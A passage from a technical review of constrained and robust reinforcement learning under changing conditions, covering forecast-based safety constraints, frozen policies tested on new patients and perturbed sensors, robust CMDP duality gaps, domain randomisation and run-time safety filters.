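The fixed constraint accounts for 98% of the reduction in violations. LILAC+ removed about two thirds of the remaining violations but earned 8% less reward. It also read the current context directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer other drivers' aggressiveness from their behaviour, and any errors would carry over into its constraints.

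*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, July 2026) addresses the possibility that an agent may adapt too slowly. Its method divides the forecast change in context by a threshold estimated from past recoveries. If the ratio exceeds 1, the method penalises risky actions more heavily in training, blocks them with a filter, or both. The experiment used DQN, an RL algorithm that learns the value of each action, with ten seeds and 20,000 training steps. The table shows the share of steps with a violation in the first 1,000 steps after a context switch, in the worst 1,000-step window, and between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a switch.

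| Variant | Early | Worst window | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 6.90% | 8.40% | 6.98% |
| Heavier penalty | 5.60% | 4.15% | 5.98% |
| Filter | 5.10% | 3.35% | 3.08% |
| Both | 4.40% | 5.35% | 4.02% |

Combining both gave the lowest early rate, while the filter alone did best on the other two measures. However, these figures provide little evidence about recovery from a change, because the context had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so each 1,000-step window after a switch contained about 500 more switches. This would explain why plain DQN's early and late rates are almost the same. The table also reports a lower violation rate for the worst 1,000-step window than for the average of other 1,000-step windows from the same run, for both the penalty and the filter, which is impossible. Without returns or a fixed-constraint baseline, it's also unclear how much the improvement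 reduced reward, if at all, or whether a simpler rule would have achieved it.

The September paper, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), gives the best evidence on forecasting itself, because it tests the method with parts removed one at a time. The method infers the context from the first moves of each episode, forecasts the context of later episodes, and adds a margin of error based on past mistakes. A filter then looks for actions that keep a safe distance from other cars under every context within that margin. The context changed only between episodes. The table gives collision rates, averaged over DQN and PPO agents, when the chance of a change between episodes was 30%.

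| Variant | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint based on current context | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecast without margin of error | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Adapting to the current context more than halved the collisions that remained under a fixed constraint. Forecasting then lowered the collision rate by only 0.7 percentage points, and the margin of error lowered it by another 1.8. Much of the benefit may therefore come from caution about the context rather than from predicting its changes. The context stays constant within an episode, so it isn't obvious how a forecast would help. The filter's formula nevertheless uses the context forecast for k *episodes* ahead to check the car's distance from others k *steps* ahead.

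These results are also preliminary because they come from only three seeds. The paper reports success on three other road layouts, but its collision rates for the highway layout, 11.76% and 0.34%, are exactly the averages of the merging results, so the labels in that table may be wrong.

The paper also proves a conditional guarantee. If the margin of error fails to cover the true context with probability α, and each distance forecast is too optimistic with probability q, the car keeps its distance for n steps with probability at least 1 − α − nq. With α at 5%, q at 1% and n at 10, that is 85%. Over 100 steps, the lower bound falls to −5%, which guarantees nothing.

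### Whether forecasting only moves the assumption

An agent can forecast change only if the change follows a pattern. The September paper explicitly assumes that the next context can be predicted from earlier ones. Critics can object that the method still needs the pattern of change to stay fixed.

The same assumption underlies older work. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, give the example of a healthcare robot that delivers medicine without touching the patient, whose movements vary. Their agent infers the current dynamics from recent observations and plans accordingly. λ can't lag because they fix it, at no less than the largest possible reward per step times the number of steps, so a single predicted violation outweighs all the reward the agent could get. The agent's model of the environment has to adapt instead.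 But in their setting, the dynamics change only at the start of an episode and always come from one fixed distribution.

The objection applies almost literally to the motorway experiments. Within each test setting, the context persists with a fixed probability, so adding it to the state would make the environment stationary, as with the rain on the floor. The agent therefore faces a stationary environment that is partly hidden from it.

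Even so, it is often more realistic to assume a stable pattern of change than no change. Traffic differs between noon and rush hour, but rush hour comes every weekday. Some evidence suggests that the September method also tolerates a change in the pattern. Its designer tuned it with at most a 15% chance of a new context per episode, and collision rates stayed below 1% when that chance rose to 30% and 50%. But those tests changed how often the context switched, which is a milder challenge than a kind of traffic the agent has never encountered.

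The margin of error doesn't remove the assumption either, because it relies on past forecast errors being typical of future ones. The September method uses only recent errors, which helps with slow drift. But just after an abrupt change, most of those errors still come from the old pattern, so the margin may be too narrow when the car most needs a wide one.

The May paper acknowledges that LILAC+ can fail if conditions change abruptly in a way its predictor doesn't cover, or if no safe fallback action exists. When they find no acceptable action, all three motorway methods fall back on a cautious one. The September paper suggests braking while staying in lane, but that may not be safe on unexpected ice.

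## Trained policies placed in changed conditions

A frozen policy keeps choosing actions in the same way even if their costs change, unlike an agent that keeps updating λ. If the conditions of use differ from those of training, the policy's expected cost may change, and nothing brings it back to the budget. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* sorts these differences by whether they affect the agent's observations, the actions it actually carries out, the environment's response, or the reward.

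### A policy that spends its whole budget

The solution to a constrained problem usually leaves no margin for extra cost. By complementary slackness, the best policy's cost equals the budget unless the budget makes no difference to the return. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves that the cost also equals the budget in any *tempting* problem, meaning one where some policy over the budget earns more than the best policy within it. Suppose the best policy within a budget of 25 had a cost of 20. The agent could follow a higher-earning policy in a small, randomly chosen share of runs and the original policy in the rest. It would earn more on average and keep its average cost within the budget, so the policy with a cost of 20 can't have been the best.

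In the two-route example (returns of 30 and 20, costs of 50 and 0), the best policy for a budget of 25 takes the short route in half its runs. If a wider hazard zone raises that route's cost from 50 to 60, the frozen policy's average cost rises to 30. Training with a budget of 20 instead leaves a margin. The resulting policy takes the short route in 40% of runs and has an average return of 24 rather than 25, but the route's cost can rise to 62.5 before the average cost exceeds 25.

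In practice, training rarely ends with the cost exactly at the budget, and some of the benchmark policies described earlier finished far below it. Their margin is accidental, and further training tends to remove it, because λ keeps falling, to a minimum of zero, while the cost is under budget. Some changes in conditions lower the cost, and then even a policy with no margin stays within the budget.

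### How much harm a small change can do

Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the probability of any set of next states differs by at most ε between training and use. Statisticians call this largest difference the *total variation distance*. The expected discounted cost of a frozen policy then changes by at most

γε/(1 − γ)²

The bound follows in three steps:

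1. The discounted cost of everything that happens after a given state lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.
2. Shifting a probability of ε from the best next states to the worst therefore adds at most ε/(1 − γ) to the expected future cost. This cost begins one step later, so it counts γ times as much.
3. The same thing can happen at every step. The discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ), and multiplying by it gives the bound.

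With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100. A guarantee from training therefore provides almost no assurance in an environment whose dynamics differ by 1%, unless the designer knows more about the difference.

The real worst case is about half as bad. Suppose a robot never incurred a cost in training, but the floor where it now works has a ditch. At each step the robot has a 1% chance of falling in, after which it can't get out and every step has a cost of 1. The probability that it is in the ditch after t steps is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, so its expected discounted cost is

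the sum over t of 0.99ᵗ(1 − 0.99ᵗ) = 100 − 50.25 = 49.75

No change of this size can do more harm than that, because a run in the new environment can be paired with a run in the old one so that the two have at most a 1% chance of diverging at each step and have the same costs until they diverge.

Over an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps, the robot would spend about 900 steps in the ditch on average, against a budget of 25. A chance of about one in 20,000 per step would use up the whole budget. But if the robot could climb out after one step, the 1% chance would add only about 10 steps in the ditch per episode. Whether the robot can recover therefore matters more here than how much the probabilities change.

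### A diabetes controller and new patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested frozen policies in a simulator of how meals and insulin affect blood glucose in different people. Every five minutes, the policy recommends an insulin dose, some carbohydrate, both or neither. Its 14 inputs include a glucose reading, the insulin still active in the body and the time until the next meal. It doesn't observe how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how quickly they absorb food, so the same dose after the same readings can affect two people differently.

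The experiment covered three conditions (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one) and three age groups (children, adolescents and adults). For each of the nine combinations, Kwon and colleagues trained a policy on one simulated patient in one-day episodes. They then froze the policy and tested it for seven days on nine other patients. They repeated this with eight algorithms and three random seeds, training each policy for 5 million steps with a cost limit of 100.

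They judged the policies by two clinical measures. *Time in range* is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The *risk index* rises as glucose becomes dangerously low or high. In the table, RCPO is the algorithm by Tessler and colleagues. FOCOPS and CUP limit policy updates in other ways but also learn a multiplier.

| Algorithm | Learns a multiplier | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
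|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| RCPO | Yes | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| FOCOPS | Yes | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CUP | Yes | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| CPO | No | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CRPO | No | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PCPO | No | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

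Under PPO-Lagrangian, the time outside the safe range rose from about 3.5 hours a day to 6. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. Every algorithm except PCPO met both requirements on the training patient, but none met either one on the new patients. PCPO had never learned to control glucose, so its performance had little room to fall. The simulator's own safeguards, which reject insulin doses when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, did not prevent these results.

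### What the drop does and doesn't establish

The adaptive penalty doesn't seem to be the specific cause. Time in range fell by 10.6 points for CPO and 10.5 for CRPO, neither of which learns a multiplier, and by 8.4 to 12.7 points for the five methods that do. All seven methods train for one set of dynamics. The comparison has no unconstrained policy, so it can't show whether constrained training made the drop larger or smaller.

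Training on only one patient also makes the test severe, like training a robot on one fixed floor plan. Safety Gym, by contrast, changes the layout in every episode. Kwon and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that patient data are scarce in practice, but a developer with a simulator could train a policy on many virtual patients, and it might do better. Some of the new patients may also be harder to treat than the training patient. Training a separate policy on each new patient would show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

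The clinical measures also differ from the constraint used in training. The training cost penalises low and high glucose, with heavier penalties for extreme values. By the published formula, a patient whose glucose stayed at 229 mg/dL all day would incur a cost of about 99, just within the limit of 100, while spending no time in the safe range. A policy could therefore meet its constraint on a new patient and still control glucose badly. Kwon and colleagues say that lower costs went with lower risk, which would make the cost a reasonable guide, but they also call the correlation negative, which contradicts this. The study is strong evidence that clinical safety got worse, but weaker evidence that the policies broke their constraint.

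An appendix describes the training patient's results as coming from seven-day episodes, like the new patients' results. The main difference between the two columns is then the change of patient. If the training patient's scores had come from one-day episodes, errors that build up over a week could have explained the drop.

A policy can do worse in evaluation than in training even if nothing in the environment changes. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) built nine industrial planning tasks, such as scheduling power stations and managing stock. They call a gap between the final round of training and the evaluation significant if it exceeds both 100 units and 30%. SAC-Lagrangian had a significant gap in cost when scheduling power stations, and both SAC-Lagrangian and its PID version had one when operating batteries on a power grid. FOCOPS and the penalty method P3O each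 had one when scheduling maintenance.

In Ramanujam and colleagues' evaluation, TRPO-Lagrangian kept the cost within the budget of 25 in five of the eight main tasks, more than any other algorithm, and SAC-Lagrangian did so in only two. Distribution shift and randomness in the environment are unlikely causes of the overruns, because the paper describes no change of conditions between training and evaluation and most of the tasks are deterministic. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC, estimate costs from data that no longer match the current policy. Penalties that adapt slowly or unstably are another possible cause. Since policies can exceed the budget even when conditions stay the same, measuring the effect of changed conditions requires testing the frozen policy under both the old conditions and the new ones.

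### Checking doses against a forecast

Kwon and colleagues then added a run-time filter without retraining the policies. A neural network predicts glucose over the next two hours by combining several learned patterns of glucose change. It weights these patterns to fit the patient's recent data, so it can adapt to a new patient. Its typical error over two hours was about 4.4 mg/dL.

The filter works as follows:

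1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favours rescue carbohydrate and discourages insulin, whatever the forecast.
2. If glucose is at least 80 mg/dL, it takes the policy's most likely insulin doses, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts the result. It then makes an action much less likely if glucose would fall below 80 mg/dL or exceed an upper threshold.
3. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, it switches the forecast check off, because small prediction errors there caused repeated and unnecessary corrections.

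The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70. Suppose the probability that the forecast overestimates glucose by more than this margin at any point in the two hours is at most α. Then an action that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 or above for those two hours with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee doesn't cover flagged actions, which can still be taken because the filter only lowers their odds by a factor of about 150 or more. It also doesn't apply while the check is off.

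The table shows how the filter changed time in range and glucose variability, both in percentage points. Variability here is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, so a positive change means larger swings.

| Algorithm | Type 1: range | Type 1: variability | Type 2, pump: range | Type 2, pump: variability | Type 2, no pump: range | Type 2, no pump: variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
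| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | −3.2 | +14.2 | −5.5 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | −0.4 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | −3.9 | +12.7 | −0.8 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| CPO | +4.7 | −2.6 | +13.5 | −6.7 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | −1.2 | +8.0 | 0.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |

With the filter, PPO-Lagrangian's time in range averaged 86.8% across the three conditions, slightly above its score on the training patient. The filter's benefit may be a little smaller than the increase from the 75.2% in the earlier comparison, because the unfiltered scores implied by these results average 77.9%. The gains of 13% to 14% that Kwon and colleagues highlight for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO occurred only in type 2 patients with pumps.

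In type 2 patients without pumps, the filter lowered the risk index under PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO but increased variability, which fell under the other five algorithms. The increase is a drawback because large swings contribute to complications even when time in range is good, according to clinical evidence cited by Kwon and colleagues.

Glucose control was often worse with a simpler, fixed-rule filter than with no filter. The simpler filter forced an insulin dose when glucose was very high, which could push glucose too low, and then forced a meal, which raised it again. The forecasting filter can only reweight what the policy proposes, so the fixed rules sometimes did better under PCPO, whose proposals were poor.

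The simulated patients followed every recommendation that the simulator's safety rules allowed. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong. They have not yet tested the system on real patients.

### Observations chosen to mislead

A policy can also become unsafe if its environment stays the same but its sensors are wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training policies with the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian, freezing them, and then changing each number in their observations by at most 0.025 or 0.05. The six simulated tasks required a car, a drone or a four-legged robot to move fast under a speed limit or to circle without leaving a safe area.

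One attack feeds the policy the false observation that leads to the highest expected cost, and the other feeds it the one that leads to the highest expected reward. In a tempting problem, every policy with a higher expected reward than the best feasible policy violates the cost constraint, so an attack that raises the reward of an optimal policy must also break that constraint.

The policies' average costs rose from between 0 and 4.6 before the attacks to between 20 and 184 during them. The initial costs were very low, so the failures can't be explained by policies having already used up their cost budgets. In the car's speed-limit task, the reward attack raised the cost from 0.2 to 184 and the reward from 561 to 625, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have seen an improvement. Liu and colleagues describe this attack as stealthy, which fits four of the six tasks. In the other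 two, both circling tasks, the reward fell sharply.

They also prove that the damage depends on how abruptly the policy's action probabilities change with its observations. Suppose a false observation changes those probabilities by at most 0.005 in total variation, γ is 0.99 and the cost per step is at most 1. Misreading one observation then adds at most 1 to the expected future cost. If every observation is attacked, their bound on the increase is about 300, which guarantees nothing because the total cost can't exceed 100.

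These attacks are a worst case because the attacker uses the policy network and its learned estimates of reward and cost. An attack designed only to change the robot's actions as much as possible often did little to raise costs, because the robot performed so badly that it stayed away from danger.

### Where the constraint carried over

Results are more mixed under random errors and physical changes. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, trained PPO, TRPO and their Lagrangian versions on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The Lagrangian versions had a budget of 25. The researchers froze one policy for each algorithm and task, then ran it for 10,000 episodes under each set of changed conditions.

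The safety test measures how often an episode's cost exceeds 100. This limit is four times the one used in training, but it applies to every episode, whereas the training limit applied only to the average. The table gives results for the car robot's Goal task. "Unfinished" is the share of episodes that didn't meet the task requirement. The noise is random error scaled to each sensor's range.

| Conditions | PPO, cost over 100 | PPO-Lagrangian, cost over 100 | TRPO-Lagrangian, cost over 100 | PPO-Lagrangian, unfinished | TRPO-Lagrangian, unfinished |
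|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Mass and friction both 25% higher | 21.6% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| Actions delayed by five steps | 12.4% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 12.7% | 1.6% |
| "Mild" layout change | 90.9% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 61.6% | 14.1% |
| "Hard" layout change | 68.3% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 45.7% | 11.1% |
| 5% observation noise | 15.3% | 14.7% | 11.7% | 73.8% | 49.9% |
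| "Hard" layout and 5% noise | 20.7% | 28.3% | 20.4% | 79.7% | 58.7% |

Changes in mass, friction and delay hardly affected the Lagrangian policies' safety. The layout results are the best evidence that constrained training can carry over to new conditions. Under the mild layout change, plain PPO exceeded a cost of 100 in more than 90% of episodes, while both Lagrangian policies did so in fewer than 5%. PPO-Lagrangian's low rate is partly due to its failure to finish most episodes. TRPO-Lagrangian finished 86% of its episodes, so its low rate is stronger evidence. The training environment already varied the layout in every episode, which may have helped.

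Observation noise removed most of this advantage. With 5% noise, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded a cost of 100 almost as often as plain PPO. A policy can still steer away from hazards with a heavier body, but it needs to detect them first. However, the noise may have been unrealistically strong, as it also reduced TRPO-Lagrangian's average return from 23 to about zero. GS and colleagues also tested separate perturbations, which they call adversarial but chose without access to the network. These had almost no effect on the car.

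Low costs under noise can also be misleading. In the Ant speed-limit task, noise at the 5% level left the robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian barely able to run, so it broke the speed limit less often. Its average cost fell from 29.7 to 2.6, while its return fell from 2,863 to −52.

GS and colleagues turn such results into certificates. They count an episode as a failure if the robot doesn't complete the task or its cost exceeds 100. A policy passes under given conditions if the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is at most 5%. They calculate this limit with the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the highest true failure rate compatible with the number of failures observed.

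The pass mark can exaggerate small differences. On the car task, TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 4.6% of episodes under unchanged conditions and did not receive a certificate because its upper limit was 5.1%. With actions delayed by five steps, it failed in 4.2% of episodes and received a certificate. GS and colleagues write that this policy is unreliable under delay, but in their results it passed seven of the nine tests with a delay.

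They also certify the average cost, using a bound that doesn't depend on how costs are distributed. On the unchanged car task, TRPO-Lagrangian's measured average was 28.9, which was over its training budget, and the certified upper limit was 43.9. Even with 10,000 episodes, certifying an upper limit of 25 by this method would require a measured average of about 10 or lower.

GS and colleagues trained only one policy for each algorithm and task, so some of these results may not hold for other training runs. On the Ant task, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded a cost of 100 in 80% of episodes before conditions changed, while TRPO-Lagrangian never did.

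GS and colleagues leave real-world tests to future work. A physical robot is likely to face several differences from its simulator at once, and the car results suggest that the effects of such differences can compound. For TRPO-Lagrangian, the hard layout alone raised the share of episodes with a cost above 100 by 1.7 percentage points, and noise alone by 8.7. Together they raised it by 17.4 points, so testing each change separately would have underestimated their combined effect.

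## Robust training and run-time filters

Designers can protect a frozen policy only through training or by monitoring it in use. They can train it to a stricter budget, train it against a set of possible environments, or add a run-time filter that replaces unsafe actions. Each method still requires an assumption about what can change.

### How much change a stricter budget covers

In the two-route example (returns of 30 and 20, costs of 50 and 0), training with a budget of 20 instead of 25 left a margin in case the short route became more dangerous. The table shows, for different training budgets, how far the cost of either the short route or the detour can rise, with the other's unchanged, before the frozen policy's average cost exceeds the real budget of 25.

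| Training budget | Return | Highest short-route cost | Highest detour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 24 | 62.5 | 8.3 |
| 12.5 | 22.5 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 21 | 250 | 22.2 |
| 0 | 20 | Any | 25 |

Halving the budget reduces the return by a tenth and keeps the policy within the original budget even if the short route's cost doubles. But if the detour's cost rises to 30, every policy in the table exceeds the budget. A margin works well when a known danger gets worse but poorly when a danger appears somewhere new, because a cautious policy spends more time in places that used to be safe.

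The price can also be much higher than in this example, as Spoor and colleagues' results for the Goal task showed.

A margin large enough to cover every change of a given size is rarely practical. By the bound in the previous section, a change of ε in the transition probabilities can raise the discounted cost by as much as 9,900ε when γ is 0.99. A budget of 25 steps per episode is about 2.5 after discounting. If the designer trains the policy to meet half that budget, the margin of 1.25 covers an ε of about 0.00013, or one chance in 8,000 per step. Even a policy with no cost in training is guaranteed to stay within the budget only for changes up to twice that size.

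As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove a bound that also takes account of how far the next state moves:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average mismatch

The mismatch is the distance between the simulator's predictions and reality after one step, and L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance. Suppose moving a robot by a metre changes its future cost by at most 0.5, and the simulator is wrong by a centimetre per step on average. With γ at 0.99, the necessary margin is 99 × 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.5, which fits within a budget of 2.5. Near the edge of a ditch, however, a centimetre can determine whether the robot falls in, so L is large and the bound is again little use.

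### Constraints for the worst environment

A *robust CMDP* replaces the single environment with a set U of possible ones. The constraint must hold in whichever member of the set is worst for the policy:

maximise the minimum of J_R(π, P) over P in U, subject to the maximum of J_C(π, P) over P in U ≤ d

P is one environment's transition probabilities. If the real environment belongs to U, a feasible policy keeps its expected cost there within the budget. The designer chooses U, and a larger set covers more changes but usually leaves fewer feasible policies.

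The proof of zero duality gap relied on averaging occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy takes each action in each state. In a robust CMDP, a policy's occupancy measure differs between environments, and the worst environment depends on the policy, so the average of two worst-case occupancy measures is not necessarily the worst-case occupancy measure of any policy.

The environment that most reduces the return can also differ from the one that most increases the cost. A sticky floor may slow a robot most, while an icy floor sends it into the most hazard zones. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) point out that the Lagrangian then combines the return from one environment with the cost from another. It no longer equals the expected total of r − λc in either environment,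 so the designer can't use an ordinary RL algorithm to maximize it.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a different duality, which doesn't help with λ because it applies only to problems without constraints. In those problems, it makes no difference whether the agent picks a policy before or after an opponent picks the environment, provided the opponent can choose separately for each state.

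### A gap that no multiplier can close

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with a duality gap. An agent in state A can stay there or try to move to state B. An attempt fails with probability p, which can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The agent always returns from B to A. Each step in A earns a reward of 1, and the constraint requires a minimum discounted time in B. The discount factor is 0.5, so the discounted time in A and B totals 2.

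Let x be the probability that the agent tries to leave A. The worst p for the return is 0.25, because the agent then leaves most often. The worst p for the constraint is 0.75, because most attempts then fail. This gives

worst-case return = 1/(0.5 + 0.1875x)

worst-case time in B = 0.125x/(0.5 + 0.0625x)

Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a minimum of 1, which no policy can meet, since even x = 1 guarantees only 2/9. Their formulas still show a gap for a feasible minimum such as 0.1, where the best feasible policy has x = 8/19, or about 0.42. The table compares this policy with the two extremes at λ = 2.455, which solves the dual problem.

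| Policy | Worst-case return | Worst-case time in B | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try to leave | 2 | 0 | 1.755 |
| Try with probability 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.1 | 1.727 |
| Always try to leave | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The dual value is 1.755 and the best achievable return is 1.727, so the gap is about 0.027. With a smaller λ the agent never tries to leave, and with a larger one it always tries. In the monitoring example, the right policy tied for best at λ*, but here another policy scores higher at every λ.

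The curve of best return against guaranteed time in B is convex, whereas the Lagrangian method needs it to be concave. In a single environment, each unit of time in B reduces return by exactly one unit. In the robust problem, the agent loses return as if most attempts succeeded but gets credit for time in B as if most failed. The first small amount of guaranteed time reduces return by 3 units per unit of time, and the last by about 2, so the extremes offer a better trade-off than a compromise. If p lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the gap shrinks to about 0.003. It vanishes only when p has a single possible value.

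Ma and colleagues explain that Zhengfei Zhang and colleagues restored strong duality in 2024 by letting the agent choose a deterministic policy at random before each run and keep it throughout. In this example, an agent that always tries to leave in 45% of runs and never tries in the rest reaches a return of 1.755 and meets the minimum on average. But in more than half its runs, it never visits B.

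Another remedy is to apply a one-sided penalty, like the one Pandit and colleagues used for language models, to any shortfall in worst-case time. With λ = 4, the three policies in the table get scores of 1.6, 1.727 and 1.455, so the right one ranks first.

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, use a penalty of this kind for settings such as merging into traffic, where other drivers may react by blocking the car. A single adversary tries to worsen the penalised total, so a moderate λ could still make small violations worthwhile, and they fix λ at a high value to prevent this. They prove that total violations, counted without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones, grow more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes that the learned model's error estimates cover the true dynamics.

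Ma and colleagues' example disproves the general theorem, but its gap is under 2% of the return, so it doesn't show that robust Lagrangian training does badly in practice. Computation may be the bigger obstacle. Kitamura and colleagues showed in 2024 that the gradients for return and cost can cancel at a poor policy, even with only two environments, and training then gets stuck there. They proposed a method that follows only one gradient at a time, but an erratum has since withdrawn its main guarantee.

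The erratum relies on *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which proves that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust CMDP can be NP-hard even when the worst case is chosen separately for each state and action. In one of the paper's examples, with two environments and no constraint, gradient descent can stay near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 although another policy achieves 0.1.

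### Training without a multiplier

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), the algorithm that Ma and colleagues propose, has no λ. It extends CRPO, one of the methods in the diabetes study. Each round, it estimates the policy's worst-case return and its worst-case value for each constraint, and then does one of three things:

- If the policy misses a constraint by more than a tolerance δ, RRPO improves that constraint and ignores the return.
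- If the constraints are satisfied but the return is more than δ below a target, it improves the return.
- If the policy meets both conditions, it saves the policy and makes that policy's return the new target.

In the published pseudocode, the last case changes the target but not the policy, so a working version needs some further step to keep looking for higher returns.

After T rounds, the theorem bounds both the shortfall in return and the constraint violation by terms of order 1/√T + c, where c is the largest total variation distance between any two environments in the set. More training shrinks the first term but not the second, so the guarantee is weakest for the large sets that offer the most protection. The proof also assumes accurate worst-case estimates and a minimum chance of visiting every state under every policy. An earlier version of the paper left out c, and Ma and colleagues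 corrected it after a public discussion of the proof. They add that ordinary CRPO, trained in one environment, should have a bound with the same kind of constant error, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for robust training.

The case for RRPO rests on small experiments. On a grid of 24 squares, the robust agent learned a longer path that stayed safe when the floor became slippery, while CRPO learned the shortest path. In a task where a car must climb a hill under a speed limit, RRPO had a much lower cost than CRPO when gravity was 20% stronger. On HalfCheetah with a limit on energy use, RRPO got more reward than a robust primal-dual method while staying within the limit. This is the only comparison with a method that uses a multiplier, and differences in tuning could explain the result as well as a duality gap could. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a primal-dual method may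 still converge when there is a gap.

Some robust methods use a multiplier to enforce a constraint that involves no safety cost. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses one to keep the worst-case return from falling between updates.

### Randomised training environments

Robotics engineers more often use *domain randomisation*, which trains one policy in many simulators with randomly drawn masses, friction and other properties. The constraint then applies to the average cost across simulators. This keeps the problem easy to solve, but the average can hide a dangerous environment. If a policy has a cost of 0 in 19 of 20 equally likely simulators and 500 in the last, its average is 25. A robot operating in conditions like those of the last simulator has a cost of 500 in every run.

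In tests by As and colleagues, this kind of training failed on two physical robots, a fast remote-controlled car and the four-legged Unitree Go1. Policies trained with domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines. The same happened on the Go1 when the researchers trained with PPO and a primal-dual method, the combination closest to PPO-Lagrangian.

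Their remedy, SPiDR, adds a margin that varies from state to state. At each step, several simulators predict the next state from the same state and action, and SPiDR adds a fixed multiple of the variance of their predictions to the cost. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations where the simulators' predictions differ widely, such as a stumble. Any constrained RL algorithm can train the policy.

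With SPiDR, both robots met their constraints. The car also performed better than with plain randomisation, because driving more slowly kept it from overshooting the target. With RAMU, another robust method, the Go1 followed commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, though As and colleagues used RAMU's default settings. In six further tests between simulators, SPiDR met every constraint, while plain randomisation met none.

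SPiDR's theorem guarantees safety if the added cost is at least as large as the effect of the true mismatch. Disagreement between simulators is only a proxy for that mismatch. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, such as a loose cable, they can agree closely and still be wrong. Each policy also had only five trials on the car or ten on the Go1, too few to reveal rare failures.

### Overriding actions instead of penalising them

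*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compares a run-time filter with a Lagrangian penalty on three simulated balancing tasks: a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The agent chooses a control input and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals are better because they reduce communication.

The filter predicts the tilt angle θ at the next update, after an interval τ:

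predicted θ = θ + τ × (rate of change of θ) + ½τ² × (acceleration of θ)

If the predicted tilt of the quadrotor exceeded 9.6°, the filter discarded the agent's action, and a standard linear controller, computed beforehand from the model, took over at the shortest interval. The Lagrangian agent received a penalty whenever the predicted tilt exceeded the same threshold, but its action went ahead. Both agents used the RL algorithm DQN.

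The table gives the share of steps on which the tilt exceeded the threshold (Haroon and colleagues call these hard violations) and the average interval. "Best" is the saved policy with the highest average reward per step in training.

| Task | Violations, penalty, final | Violations, penalty, best | Violations, filter | Interval, penalty, best | Interval, filter, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 43.49% | 7.95% | 0% | 0.304 s | 0.385 s |
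| Cart-pole | 0.26% | 0.00% | 0% | 0.149 s | 0.308 s |
| Quadrotor | 59.35% | 35.40% | 0% | 0.188 s | 0.281 s |

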